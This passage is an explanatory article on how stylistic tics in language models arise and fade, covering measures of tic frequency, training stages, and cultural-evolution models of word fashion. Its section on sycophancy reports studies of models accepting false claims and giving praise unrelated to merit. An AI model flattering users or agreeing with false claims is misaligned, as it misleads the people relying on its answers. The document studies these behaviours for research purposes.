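# How stylistic tics arise, spread and fade across generations of language models

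## What is a verbal tic in a language model, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting what text should come next. A verbal tic is a word, punctuation mark or phrase pattern that a model repeats across contexts with little need for it. For example, ChatGPT became known for the verb "delve". Several models use many em dashes in both emails and essays, and many open an answer with "That's a great question!" whatever the question.

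A tic appears in one model generation, sometimes passes to others, and often becomes less common once enough people have noticed it. A generation is one released version in a developer's line of models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or the later GPT-5.4. Tracking a tic across generations requires a measure that is comparable between models, which a plain count of occurrences does not provide.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, define a tic in much the same way, as a formulaic expression that appears disproportionately often whatever the conversation is about. In the April 2026 text of the paper, they name five kinds. Sycophantic openers praise the user's message ("Excellent observation!"). Pseudo-empathetic affirmations express understanding by formula ("I completely understand your concern"). Hedging phrases soften an assertion in advance ("It's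 important to note that..."). Overused vocabulary covers single words like "tapestry" and "nuanced", and filler transitions are connectives like "Furthermore" that pad an answer. A punctuation mark can also be a tic, as can a sentence frame like "not just X, but Y", in which most of the words change each time, but neither fits obviously into these five kinds.

### When repetition is not a tic

Some repetition is just competent writing, like greeting the recipient by name in every draft of an email. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) collected up to ten answers from each of eighteen models to each of 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay, and measured how often a model's answers to the same task began with the same five words. In email, the most common opening was a greeting to the person named in the prompt (like "hi carol thanks for reaching")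 in 474 of 536 combinations of model and task. Removing greetings and headings before counting lowered every model's repetition score, by between 1.2 and 8.7 points out of 100.

Some phrases recur in fiction because they are genre conventions. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), human reviewers checked 80 leading candidates for overused story openers in English and Spanish. They judged 94% to be slop, the popular word for mass-produced AI prose, and accepted the rest, including "once upon a time", as genre conventions. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes a similar sorting of words for animals and monsters in its training data. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, presumably because people had asked about frogs.

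Human norms also differ by genre. The statistician Alex Reinhart remarks in Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human or Is It AI* that people adapt their writing to the situation, while models write a certain way and do not necessarily adapt. A model's emails should therefore be compared with human emails. Roongta and colleagues used a separate human reference for each of their four genres, all from before ChatGPT: some 50,000 emails sent at the energy company Enron, 60,000 blog posts, 120,000 tweets and 250,000 Discord messages. Even a baseline from the right genre can fit badly. The tweets reflect the character limit of 2009, and nobody in these collections was responding to the prompts that the models received. The Enron emails contain no em dashes, so it is impossible to calculate how many times more often a model uses them.

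A tic is even harder to measure when the same form is sometimes needed and sometimes empty. "It's not a bug, it's a design choice" may correct a real misunderstanding or deny something nobody had claimed. A search for the words cannot separate the two cases, so someone has to read the passage. Wu and colleagues cite a writer on Weibo, the Chinese social network, who pointed out that ordinary human prose uses such contrasts too and recommended judging whole passages.

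### Counting answers

The October 2026 text of Wu and colleagues' paper, a critical review of the evidence, accordingly proposes two measures. Take $N$ answers from one model, in one language and one kind of task. Response incidence is the share of those answers that contain the pattern $p$ at all:

$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in answer } i\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the pattern occurs in answer $i$ and 0 if it does not. Contextually unwarranted incidence multiplies each term by a human judgement, $A_{i,p}$, which is 1 if at least one use in that answer is unnecessary or inappropriate and 0 otherwise:

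$$U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in answer } i\}\,A_{i,p}$$

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers and finds a certain phrase in 120 of them, once each. Raters read the 120 and judge the phrase needless in 90. Response incidence is 12% and unwarranted incidence is 9%, so three quarters of the uses were needless. Another phrase might appear in 60% of answers and also be needless in 9% of all answers. It would bother readers just as often, but the model would be using it well 85% of the time, so banning it would probably do more harm than good.

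Response incidence is easier to measure because a computer can count it. For example, RTÉ Brainstorm cited a Washington Post study in which 70% of the sampled ChatGPT messages contained an emoji. That figure doesn't measure how many of the emoji were out of place.

Both shares carry sampling error. With 1,000 independent answers, a measured share of 12% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The margin is usually wider if the answers come from fifty conversations of twenty turns each, because turns within a conversation resemble one another. Wu and colleagues therefore advise calculating the uncertainty by conversation.

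Measuring unwarranted incidence also requires people to agree on what is needless, and they may not. Researchers gauge agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Roongta and colleagues note that when Shaib and colleagues had people label texts as slop or not slop, kappa was between −0.15 and 0.29, which is poor. Raters seem to agree more on a narrower question. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave two experienced schoolteachers a definition of praise, with no further training, and asked them which answers praised the user excessively. Their kappa was 0.58. Unwarranted incidence is therefore probably workable as a measure if raters judge one pattern at a time and have examples of appropriate use, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

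### Counting words, and the trouble with length

Researchers often report occurrences per 1,000 words instead. This measures how dense the pattern is in the text, which can change even when the chance of a reader meeting it in an answer does not. Suppose the 1,000 answers in the example above average 200 words, and the phrase appears once in each of the 120 answers that use it. It then occurs 120 times in 200,000 words, or 0.6 times per 1,000. If the next model's answers average 800 words and 120 of them still use the phrase once, density falls by three quarters, to 0.15, but the share of answers containing the phrase stays at 12%.

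Response incidence, the share of answers containing a word, can also rise when answers get longer, even if the word's density stays the same. A word that occurs at random at a steady rate of 0.6 per 1,000 words has about an 11% chance of appearing in a 200-word answer and about a 38% chance in an 800-word answer ($1-e^{-0.12}$ and $1-e^{-0.48}$). The better measure depends on the tic. Response incidence suits an opener, which can occur only once per answer. Density is more informative for a punctuation mark, which can occur anywhere, because nearly all long answers will contain at least one.

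Newer models write much longer answers. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared texts by 2024 models with texts they generated from 2026 models using the same prompts. On health misinformation, the GPT-3.5 texts total about 300,000 words and the GPT-5.4 Mini texts about 1.26 million. The newer set contains 43 times as many contractions such as "don't" (1,557 against 36), but the rate per million words rose only about tenfold, from 120 to 1,236. Length also distorts measures of vocabulary. The type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. Terse older models therefore tended to score best on it.

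The measured rate also depends on how answers are averaged. One use in a 50-word answer is a rate of 20 per 1,000 words, and one use in a 950-word answer is a rate of about 1. The mean of the two rates is 10.5, but pooling the two answers gives a rate of 2. Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged the rates of individual answers for the models but pooled the human texts, which gives short model answers extra weight in the comparison. A few extreme answers can also distort an average. DeepSeek V4 Pro got the worst score of the eighteen models for excess length, even though its typical answer was under the limit, largely because it three times answered a request for 25 to 70 words with more than 2,000.

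A text search can miss a tic if models write the same word with different characters. Rudnicka and Juzek found that the models in their collection used eight different characters for apostrophes, and that their first search had missed contractions as a result. A tic that seems to disappear between two generations may therefore only be written with different characters.

None of these counts shows whether a model returns to the same words when it gets the same task again. Roongta and colleagues' opener score does. They take the share $p$ of a model's $N$ answers that begin with the most common opening, then correct for the fact that ten entirely different answers would still give a share of one in ten:

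$$T = 100 \times \frac{p - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

If four answers out of ten begin with the same five words, the score is 33. Mistral Large scored 91.2, or about nine answers in ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least repetitive model on this test, scored 24.8, or about three in ten.

### Tics and sycophancy

Flattering openers and stock phrases of empathy resemble sycophancy, and people often treat all three as one problem. Sycophancy, in its core sense, is unearned agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that researchers have tested for it by checking whether a model accepts false claims, endorses what the user did in a personal conflict, supports the user's existing politics, or lets a questionable framing pass. Usage of the term varies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions two researchers who switched from "sycophancy"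 to "agreeableness bias" between drafts of a paper. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines sycophancy to include excessive praise and contrition as well as agreement.

A tic and unearned agreement can each occur without the other. If a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5, the answer "Great question! It's 6" contains a tic but doesn't agree with the error, while "Yes, 5" is sycophantic but contains no stock phrase.

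Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found a corresponding split inside models. They used sums and simple facts that the models had been shown to know, and varied separately whether the user's claim was true and whether the answer contained praise. For each behaviour, they computed the average difference between the model's internal activations with and without it, then added that difference back while the model was generating answers. Adding the difference for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but left praise almost unchanged, and adding the one for praise had little effect on agreement. The researchers had written blunt praise ("You are fantastic") into the example answers themselves. Their result shows that the two behaviours can be changed separately, but not that ordinary training keeps them separate.

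Tics and unearned agreement therefore call for different evidence. A researcher can identify a tic by counting how often an expression appears and judging whether it is needed, but to identify unearned agreement they must know the right answer, or at least what would justify a change of mind. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the model's first answer, the user's challenge, any new evidence and the revised answer, then separating revisions towards the truth from those away from it.

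Praise is hard to classify because it can be a stock phrase and flattery at once. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated how much praise each user's contribution warranted, given its quality and the ability expected of that user, and compared this with the praise the model gave. Warranted praise rose from 0.04 on their scale in the least deserving tenth of cases to 8.12 in the most deserving tenth, while GPT-5.4's actual praise stayed between 0.43 and 1.87. Praise that varies so little with merit fits the definition of a tic rather well, although it did vary with the subject. Human annotators found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's answers on moral questions and in none on economics.

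A single score for verbal tics and sycophancy confuses the two. The April version of Wu and colleagues' paper used such a score, the "Verbal Tic Index", which gave 30% of its weight to a sycophancy score based on flattering openers and stock expressions of empathy. Across eight models, the sycophancy score correlated at −0.87 with how natural people found the writing. This suggests that readers find such phrases artificial, though eight models is a small sample. The score did not test whether the models accept false claims. The October version offers a protocol "rather than a validated composite index".

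### How developers train a model, and where a tic can get in

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict text across a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate chosen example answers, often written by earlier models. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes this step as teaching the model the format of following instructions.

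Next the developer pays people, known as raters, to compare or score answers. Raters cannot read the millions of answers that training requires, so the developer uses their judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Any score that training pushes a model to raise is called a reward signal. It can come from the reward model or from a program, such as one that checks arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, the main model generates many answers, called rollouts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A simpler method, rejection sampling, picks the highest-scoring answers and trains the model on those.

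Before release, the developer usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. After release, the model's answers spread, and some become synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. The developer may deliberately select them for the next generation's SFT, or they may be included in text gathered from the web. A tic can enter at each stage, and the developer can also try to remove it there.

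| Stage | How a tic can enter | How a developer can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The text collection is rich in the pattern | Filter or rebalance the collection |
| SFT | The example answers contain it | Edit or drop those examples |
| Rater comparisons | Raters favour answers that contain it, perhaps without noticing | Change the instructions or the pool of raters |
| Reward model and other reward signals | The score favours the pattern itself, beyond anything raters wanted | Correct or withdraw the signal |
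| Reinforcement learning | A small advantage in score makes the pattern more common in rollouts, round after round | Penalise needless uses |
| System prompt | The instructions ask for a style that brings the pattern with it | Rewrite them, or forbid the pattern |
| Release | Users choose a setting or personality that encourages it | Retire the setting |
| Reuse of outputs | The next model learns from answers that contain it | Filter the answers before reuse |

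OpenAI's account of its models' frequent mentions of goblins documents several of these openings. A reward signal favoured answers with creature words, and creature words then turned up in many of the SFT examples for a later model, GPT-5.5. The company withdrew the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that lets users remove it. Such an instruction suppresses the tic in one product without changing the underlying model. Someone who counted goblins in Codex would be measuring the model and its instructions together, and could mistake the effect of a new prompt for an improvement in the model. Wu and colleagues advise researchers to record the exact model version, the date and the system instructions with every sample.

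## How do words and phrases come into and go out of fashion among people?

People also take up words, use them heavily for a while and then drop them. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how habits and tastes spread by copying, explain such changes with models borrowed from genetics. The models track variants, or competing ways of doing the same thing, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". In each round, everyone chooses a variant, usually by copying somebody from the round before. The models differ mainly in what makes a person copy one variant instead of another.

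Much of the evidence comes from first names and dog breeds, because governments and kennel clubs have counted them for decades. Like words, both are fairly arbitrary choices. But parents name only a few children, while speakers choose words all day, so the mechanisms of change probably carry over to words better than the exact rates do.

### Neutral copying

In the simplest model, nobody prefers any variant. Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007), in *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*, describe a population of $N$ people. In each round a small fraction of them, $\mu$, invent something new, and each of the others copies a person picked at random from the previous round. Leaving inventions aside, a copier picks a variant with share $x$ with probability $x$, so its expected share in the next round is the same as its share now:

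$$E[x_{t+1}] = x_t$$

The actual share will usually be a little higher or lower by chance. The typical size of the change is $\sqrt{x(1-x)/N}$. For a variant at 1%, that is about one percentage point in a population of 100 and a tenth of a point in a population of 10,000. These chance changes accumulate over many rounds, a process called drift. If nobody invents new variants, all but one eventually die out.

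A variant that 1% of speakers use has a 1% chance of replacing all the others. Its expected share stays at 1% throughout, and its actual share must end at either zero or 100%, so it must reach 100% one time in a hundred. One variant must eventually replace the rest, but it need not be better than them.

Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, modelled learners who hear a sample of speech, estimate how common each variant is and then speak accordingly. A chain of such learners behaves like a population under genetic drift, so a model from genetics can apply to language even though people learn languages instead of inheriting them. *Words as alleles* also reports that this neutral model reproduces the S-shaped curve of many language changes, the distribution of word frequencies and the link between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction.

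Neutral copying makes a prediction about popularity charts that researchers can test. In simulations by Bentley and colleagues, the number of new entries per round, $z$, on a list of the $y$ most popular variants was

$$z = y\sqrt{\mu}$$

Longer lists and more inventive populations therefore have more turnover, but the size of the population makes no difference. The Billboard album chart provided a test when it grew from 150 places to about 200 in 1967. The number of new albums per week rose from about 8 to about 11, roughly in proportion, and turnover averaged 5.6% of the chart per week for over twenty years. Names and dog breeds also fitted the rule fairly well. The popularity of Dalmatians rose too sharply for neutral copying to explain, and the researchers attributed the rise to Disney's re-release of *101 Dalmatians*.

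Data that fit a random-copying model are only weak evidence that people copy at random. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that the popularity of first names follows an almost entirely deterministic course, even though the numbers of common and rare names at any one time look just like the result of drift. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017), which analysed every name registered in South Australia from 1944 to 2013, found that the common names looked neutral and the rare ones did not. A list of the most popular names can therefore hide a preference visible in the full records. Blythe (2011) recommends neutral copying as a null model for language, the explanation that researchers should try to rule out before they propose another.

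### Selection and the S-shaped curve

Selection is any systematic preference that makes people more likely to copy one variant than another. A word may be easier to pronounce, or people may associate it with someone they admire. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, use a formula in which selection multiplies a variant's odds, $x/(1-x)$, by $e^s$ in each round. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, then rises by $s$ per round, apart from chance fluctuations:

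$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = \ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} + s$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the preference. It is negative if people avoid the variant, and $s = 0$ gives neutral copying.

A variant used by 1% of speakers has odds of 1 to 99, and one used by half of them has odds of 1 to 1. Going from 1% to 50% therefore takes $\ln(99)/s$ rounds, or about $4.6/s$, which is about 460 rounds at $s = 0.01$ and 92 at $s = 0.05$. Going from 50% to 99% takes the same number of rounds.

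The share itself grows by about $s\,x(1-x)$ per round, which is very little when the variant is either rare or nearly universal. At $s = 0.05$, the share grows by 0.05 percentage points per round when it is at 1% and by 1.25 points when it is at 50%. This produces the S-shaped curve, and it also means a word can seem to appear suddenly when people have been favouring it for a long time. A variant that started with one speaker in 10,000 would need 92 rounds at $s = 0.05$ to reach 1%.

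But an S-shaped rise does not prove selection. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) got a smooth S by taking a simulated series that fluctuated purely by chance and averaging it over long periods, as historians of language usually have to do with old texts. They therefore tested drift against selection directly, using a collection of more than 400 million words of American English from 1810 to 2009. For 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, like "lighted" and "lit", they measured how the share of each form changed from one period to the next. Once each change is scaled by the amount that chance would typically produce at that share, the changes should roughly cancel out under drift but tend in one direction under selection.

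Six verbs passed the test for selection. Speakers were moving towards the irregular form in four ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and towards the regular form in two ("weaved" and "smelled"). At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests would produce about two positive results by chance alone, so the estimated false-discovery rate was 30%. For most of the verbs, drift was enough to explain the change.

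Whether selection can overcome drift depends on the product $Ns$. In studies of language, $N$ is not simply the number of speakers. It measures how steady usage is, and it tends to be higher for common words, which people hear more often. A standard result from population genetics gives the chance that a variant starting at share $x$ eventually takes over:

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2Nsx}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

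Newberry and colleagues estimated the size of $Ns$ at 30.5 for "lit" and 1.67 for "knit". If a favoured form starts at 1%, the formula gives it a 46% chance of taking over when $Ns$ is 30.5, but only a 3.4% chance when $Ns$ is 1.67. Under neutral copying, the chance would be 1%. A real preference can therefore be too weak to make much difference, especially for a rare word.

Later work supports the general finding more strongly than it supports the list of verbs. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) replicated the overall result but found that the result for a single verb depends heavily on how researchers divide the texts into periods. Guerrero Montero and colleagues then re-analysed the same 36 verbs with a method that handles very rare and very common forms better. Ten verbs showed the most consistent evidence of selection, but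 only "light", "wake" and "smell" were also among the original six. The ten also included "burn" and "spill", which the earlier test had attributed to drift. It seems safe to say that both drift and selection change English, but claims about any particular word need more caution.

The value of $s$ does not explain why people prefer a form, so researchers look for the cause by comparing groups of words. For example, Guerrero Montero and colleagues suspected that speakers avoid adding "-ed" to a verb that already ends in "d" or "t", as in "bleeded". In a larger collection of books, selection favoured the irregular form in 9 of 19 such verbs, compared with 7 of 34 others. Newberry and colleagues propose rhyme as another cause. "Dove" gained on "dived" as cars made "drove" more common, and "quit" gained on "quitted" as people used "hit" and "split" more.

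### When popularity itself matters

In frequency-dependent selection, people's preference for a variant depends on how common it already is, unlike the preferences for the variant itself described so far. People may conform by choosing what most others choose, or they may avoid the popular choice.

Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, give a formula that covers all of these cases. The chance of choosing variant $i$, whose current share is $p_i$, is

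$$P_i = \frac{p_i^{\,J}\,e^{\beta U_i}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,J}\,e^{\beta U_j}}$$

$U_i$ is how useful or attractive the variant is, $\beta$ is how clearly people can see this, and $J$ is how strongly they respond to popularity. With $J = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, people copy neutrally. With $J = 1$ and a positive $\beta$, the more attractive variant gains by ordinary selection. If $J$ is above 1, people conform. A variant at 40% with one equally attractive rival would fall to 31% in the next round at $J = 2$, but rise to 45% at $J = 0.5$.

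Conformity explains why some choices become entrenched. Nearly all English speakers call baseball "baseball", and anyone who used another word would be hard to understand. People have less reason to conform when choosing first names, because part of a name's purpose is to distinguish one person from another.

In *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, Newberry and Plotkin (2021) measured this preference in the names of 245 million Americans born since 1935. They sorted names by how common they were in a given year and estimated the average growth rate in each group. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than one in 100 shrank by 1.6%. Between these groups, growth fell steadily as the logarithm of a name's frequency rose. France, Norway and the Netherlands showed a similar pattern. In all four countries, growth reached zero between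 8 and 32 births per 10,000, although their populations differ by a factor of nearly 70.

Ordinary selection operates alongside this. Biblical names had an advantage at every level of popularity. They made up nearly 40% of the most common group of names but only 2% of the rarest group. Variants that succeed despite being common probably have some other appeal.

### Why fashions fall

A dislike of common things cannot produce a boom and bust by itself. Growing at 1.4% a year, a name would take about fifty years to double its share. A preference that depends only on frequency would also push a name towards the share at which it stops growing, and keep it there. In a real fashion, a name passes through the same share twice, first while rising and later while falling, so something other than its frequency must have changed.

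Novelty may be one reason fashions rise and fall. Newberry and Plotkin studied 153 dog breeds in American registrations from 1926 to 2005, and found that the rarest breeds grew by 16% a year on average while the most common slowly declined. They reproduced both this pattern and the booms and busts with a model in which each new breed is slightly more attractive than the one before. An existing breed's advantage over the rest therefore shrinks by about one percentage point a year, even though the breed itself doesn't change. At that rate, a breed that starts out growing at 20% a year would peak after twenty years at about seven times its original share, and return to its original share after forty.

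Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012), in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, explain the fall without any taste for novelty. In their model, people copy each other's likes and dislikes as well as each other's behaviour. Take a slang word like "groovy". Some people use it and like it ($B$), some like it but do not use it yet ($P$), some use it without caring for it ($T$), and others do neither ($O$). People meet in pairs, and one may copy the other's usage, attitude or both. Someone who likes the word is more likely to copy a person who uses it, by an extra chance $g$. Someone who uses it without liking it is more likely to drop it after meeting a person who does neither, by an extra chance $d$. If the letters stand for the share of people in each group, the word spreads as long as

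$$g\,P\,(T+B) > d\,T\,O$$

At first many people like the word and few use it, so usage grows. But people who like the word are also more likely to copy its users, some of whom are indifferent to it. Enthusiasts pick up this indifference more often than indifferent users pick up enthusiasm, so fewer people like the word over time. Eventually most users are indifferent to it, and they drop it as they meet people who never used it.

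The simplest version of the model cannot explain why people first come to like a word, so Acerbi and colleagues simulated many traits at once. They found that a liking can spread if the people others tend to copy happen to have it. In these simulations, liking rose and fell before usage did, on average by about a fifth of the trait's lifetime. A survey of attitudes might therefore detect the end of a fashion while usage is still rising.

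The model also predicts that traits that rise quickly will fall quickly, because every stage goes faster when many people like a trait at the start. Acerbi and colleagues found this correlation in American first names and in dog breeds. Neutral copying does not produce it, since a variant's next share then depends only on its current share. The researchers also simulated the older theory that fashions start with high-status people, who abandon them once others catch up. That model did produce the correlation, but none of its traits stayed popular for long, whereas names like Mary and John have. The researchers acknowledge that a more elaborate status model might do better.

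Berger and Le Mens (2009), in *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes*, had already found in over a century of French and American records that names that caught on quickly also died out faster. Their more direct explanation is that people recognise a fad and think less of it. Expectant parents were more hesitant about names that had recently risen sharply. Gureckis and Goldstone (2009), however, found that American parents in recent decades tended to choose names that were already on the rise. These findings could both be true if growing popularity makes a name attractive until the rise is steep enough to look like a fad, but neither study establishes this.

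The correlation in the records is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Kessler and colleagues got similar speeds of adoption and abandonment from a model in which a name spreads like an infection, with delay and memory, and nobody dislikes fads. The evidence from individual parents therefore supports Berger and Le Mens's explanation better than the historical pattern does. The choice of which names to include also affects the results. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* shows that looking only at things that rose and fell exaggerates the effect of changes in popularity and understates the effect of age. Acerbi and colleagues analysed only names that had reached a share of at least 0.1%.

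People may also drop a habit because of who else has it. The seven studies in *Who drives divergence?* (2008) found that people abandon tastes that might identify them with a group they do not want to belong to. In one study, undergraduates stopped wearing a wristband after students from a more studious dormitory nearby adopted it. On this account, who shares a habit matters more than how many people do, so a word could fall out of favour with one group while it was still spreading in another.

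### What happens when people notice

In these models, a word can decline without anyone commenting on it. The American linguist William Labov, however, classified features of speech by how conscious people are of them. An indicator differs between social groups, but speakers do not notice it or adjust it to the occasion. In the early 1960s, for example, residents of Martha's Vineyard who felt strongly attached to the island tended to pronounce the vowels in "right" and "house" in a distinctive way without being aware of it. A marker changes with the occasion. New Yorkers, for example, pronounced the "r" in words like "fourth" more often when speaking carefully. People openly discuss and often mock a stereotype, such as "toity-toid street" for New York's 33rd Street.

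A feature that becomes a stereotype may go from being favoured to being avoided, which would make $s$ negative in the selection formula. If $s$ went from 0.05 to −0.05, a variant at 50% would take 92 rounds to fall back to 1%, as long as it had taken to rise. At −0.2, it would take 23 rounds. Mockery does not always have this effect. Younger New Yorkers had largely given up the "toity-toid" vowel by the 1960s, but "dese" and "dose" for "these" and "those" persisted despite generations of ridicule. The stereotype can also persist after the feature has become rare, so people may go on complaining about something they seldom hear.

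Even when a decline and public disapproval coincide, the decline may have started first. Guerrero Montero and colleagues examined this with Spanish spelling, where the dates of official disapproval are known exactly. The Real Academia Española, which sets the standard for the language, abolished certain spellings in 1763, 1815 and 1881. The researchers tracked five groups of affected words in digitised books and used a program to find the year when the strength of selection changed, without giving it the reform dates. In all five groups, the detected year was within twelve years of the reform.

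| Reform | Year of reform | Detected year | $s$ of old spelling before | $s$ of old spelling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ss" becomes "s" | 1763 | 1775 | −0.008 | −0.37 |
| "x" becomes "j" | 1815 | 1825 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| "y" becomes "i" inside words | 1815 | 1815 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Some words ending in "n" gain an accent | 1881 | 1890 | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| Some words ending in "n" lose an accent | 1881 | 1880 | +0.13 | −0.53 |

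In three groups, writers turned against the old spelling much more strongly after the reform. The clearest case is the words that lost an accent, because writers had been moving towards the accented form until then. But in the two groups from 1815, the old spelling was already in steep decline, and the academy seems to have endorsed a change that was well under way. These results probably overstate what public ridicule could achieve, because a spelling rule that printers and schools enforce is a stronger intervention.

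### Signs that separate the accounts

The accounts predict different histories for a word. The differences are easiest to see on a plot of the word's log-odds against time, because constant selection gives a straight line.

| Account | Shape of the rise | Speed of the fall | Relation to public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral copying | Log-odds wander up and down | Unrelated to the speed of the rise | None |
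| Constant selection | Log-odds rise in a straight line | No lasting fall unless a more attractive rival appears | None |
| Dislike of common variants | Growth slows as the variant spreads | Levels off instead of collapsing | None needed |
| Novelty, or copied preferences | Growth slows before the peak | Fast if the rise was fast | The fall can start without it |
| Stigma | Any shape | Depends on the strength of the aversion | The fall starts or steepens after it |

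The shape of the rise is the weakest of these signs, because averaging over long periods can make drift look like selection. Shorter periods help only if each contains enough text to measure the share accurately. The speed of the fall is more informative, but it has to be compared across many words, including those that never became popular, because a single word could rise and fall quickly by chance.

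To test whether stigma made a word decline, a researcher needs to know when people began complaining about it and how often it was used from well before then. If the word peaked two years before the first complaints, they cannot have started its decline, although they may have hastened it. People are also most likely to complain about a word near its peak, when a passing fashion would be about to decline anyway. A better test would compare the word with others that rose just as fast and became just as common, but that nobody mocked.

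## Do these models of fashion apply to language models?

A model of fashion needs variants, a way of passing them on and, unless people copy at random, a preference for some variants over others. A developer's successive language models have all three.

In language models, the variants come from sampling. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce some answers with "delve" and some without. Reinforcement learning trains the model on these sampled answers, so it can make a rare phrase common, but it cannot reward a phrase that never appears in them.

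Variants pass from one model to the next through text, either as SFT examples that earlier models wrote or as web pages that contain their answers. Much of the selection comes from rewards. A reward that is slightly higher for answers containing a certain phrase acts like the preference $s$ among human speakers. People also select variants when they decide which examples to keep for SFT or which of several answers to publish. In a neutral chain, each model would imitate its predecessor's answers and nobody would score or filter them.

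### From reward to selection

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, generally the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty discourages training from chasing high scores into strange or repetitive text. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = E_{\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model produces answer $a$, $\pi_0(a)$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $r(a)$ is the answer's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the formula for popularity among people.

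This problem has an exact solution, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, starts by substituting $\pi^*$ into the first formula to get $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is fixed, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

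Now suppose that answers with a tic score $\Delta$ more than answers that are otherwise just as good. If the tic appears in a share $x_0$ of the reference model's answers, its share $x$ after training satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}$$

This is the selection formula for human language, with $s = \Delta/\beta$. The size of a tic therefore depends on the penalty as well as the reward. A bonus of 0.11 points triples the odds when $\beta$ is 0.1 and multiplies them by nine when $\beta$ is 0.05.

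The condition that the answers are otherwise just as good matters. In general, training multiplies the odds of a tic by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers with the tic, divided by the same average over those without it. A word can therefore become more common even if raters don't reward the word itself. If "delve" occurred mostly in thorough answers and raters liked thoroughness, "delve" would spread too. Because of this effect, which geneticists call hitchhiking, a tic's rise does not show that anyone liked the tic.

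The formula also describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. So $\beta$ is probably best read as a measure of how far the developer lets the model move, whatever the method.

Similar arithmetic applies without reinforcement learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces several candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to $e^{r}$. With very many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a tic by $e^{\Delta}$, so $t$ rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning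 with $\beta = 1/t$. Offering fewer candidates slows this down. With four, no output can become more than four times as likely in one round. The image generator Midjourney works much like this. It offers four pictures per request, and one public dataset includes only those that users chose to enlarge.

### When a tic takes off

As a hypothetical example, suppose a phrase appears in 0.1% of answers and reinforcement learning triples its odds in each generation. If every new reference model fully inherits its predecessor's habit, the odds grow by a factor of $3^5 = 243$ in five generations, and the phrase reaches about 20% of answers. Tripling the odds corresponds to $s \approx 1.1$. At that strength, a phrase goes from 1% to 50% of answers in about four generations, compared with 92 rounds at $s = 0.05$.

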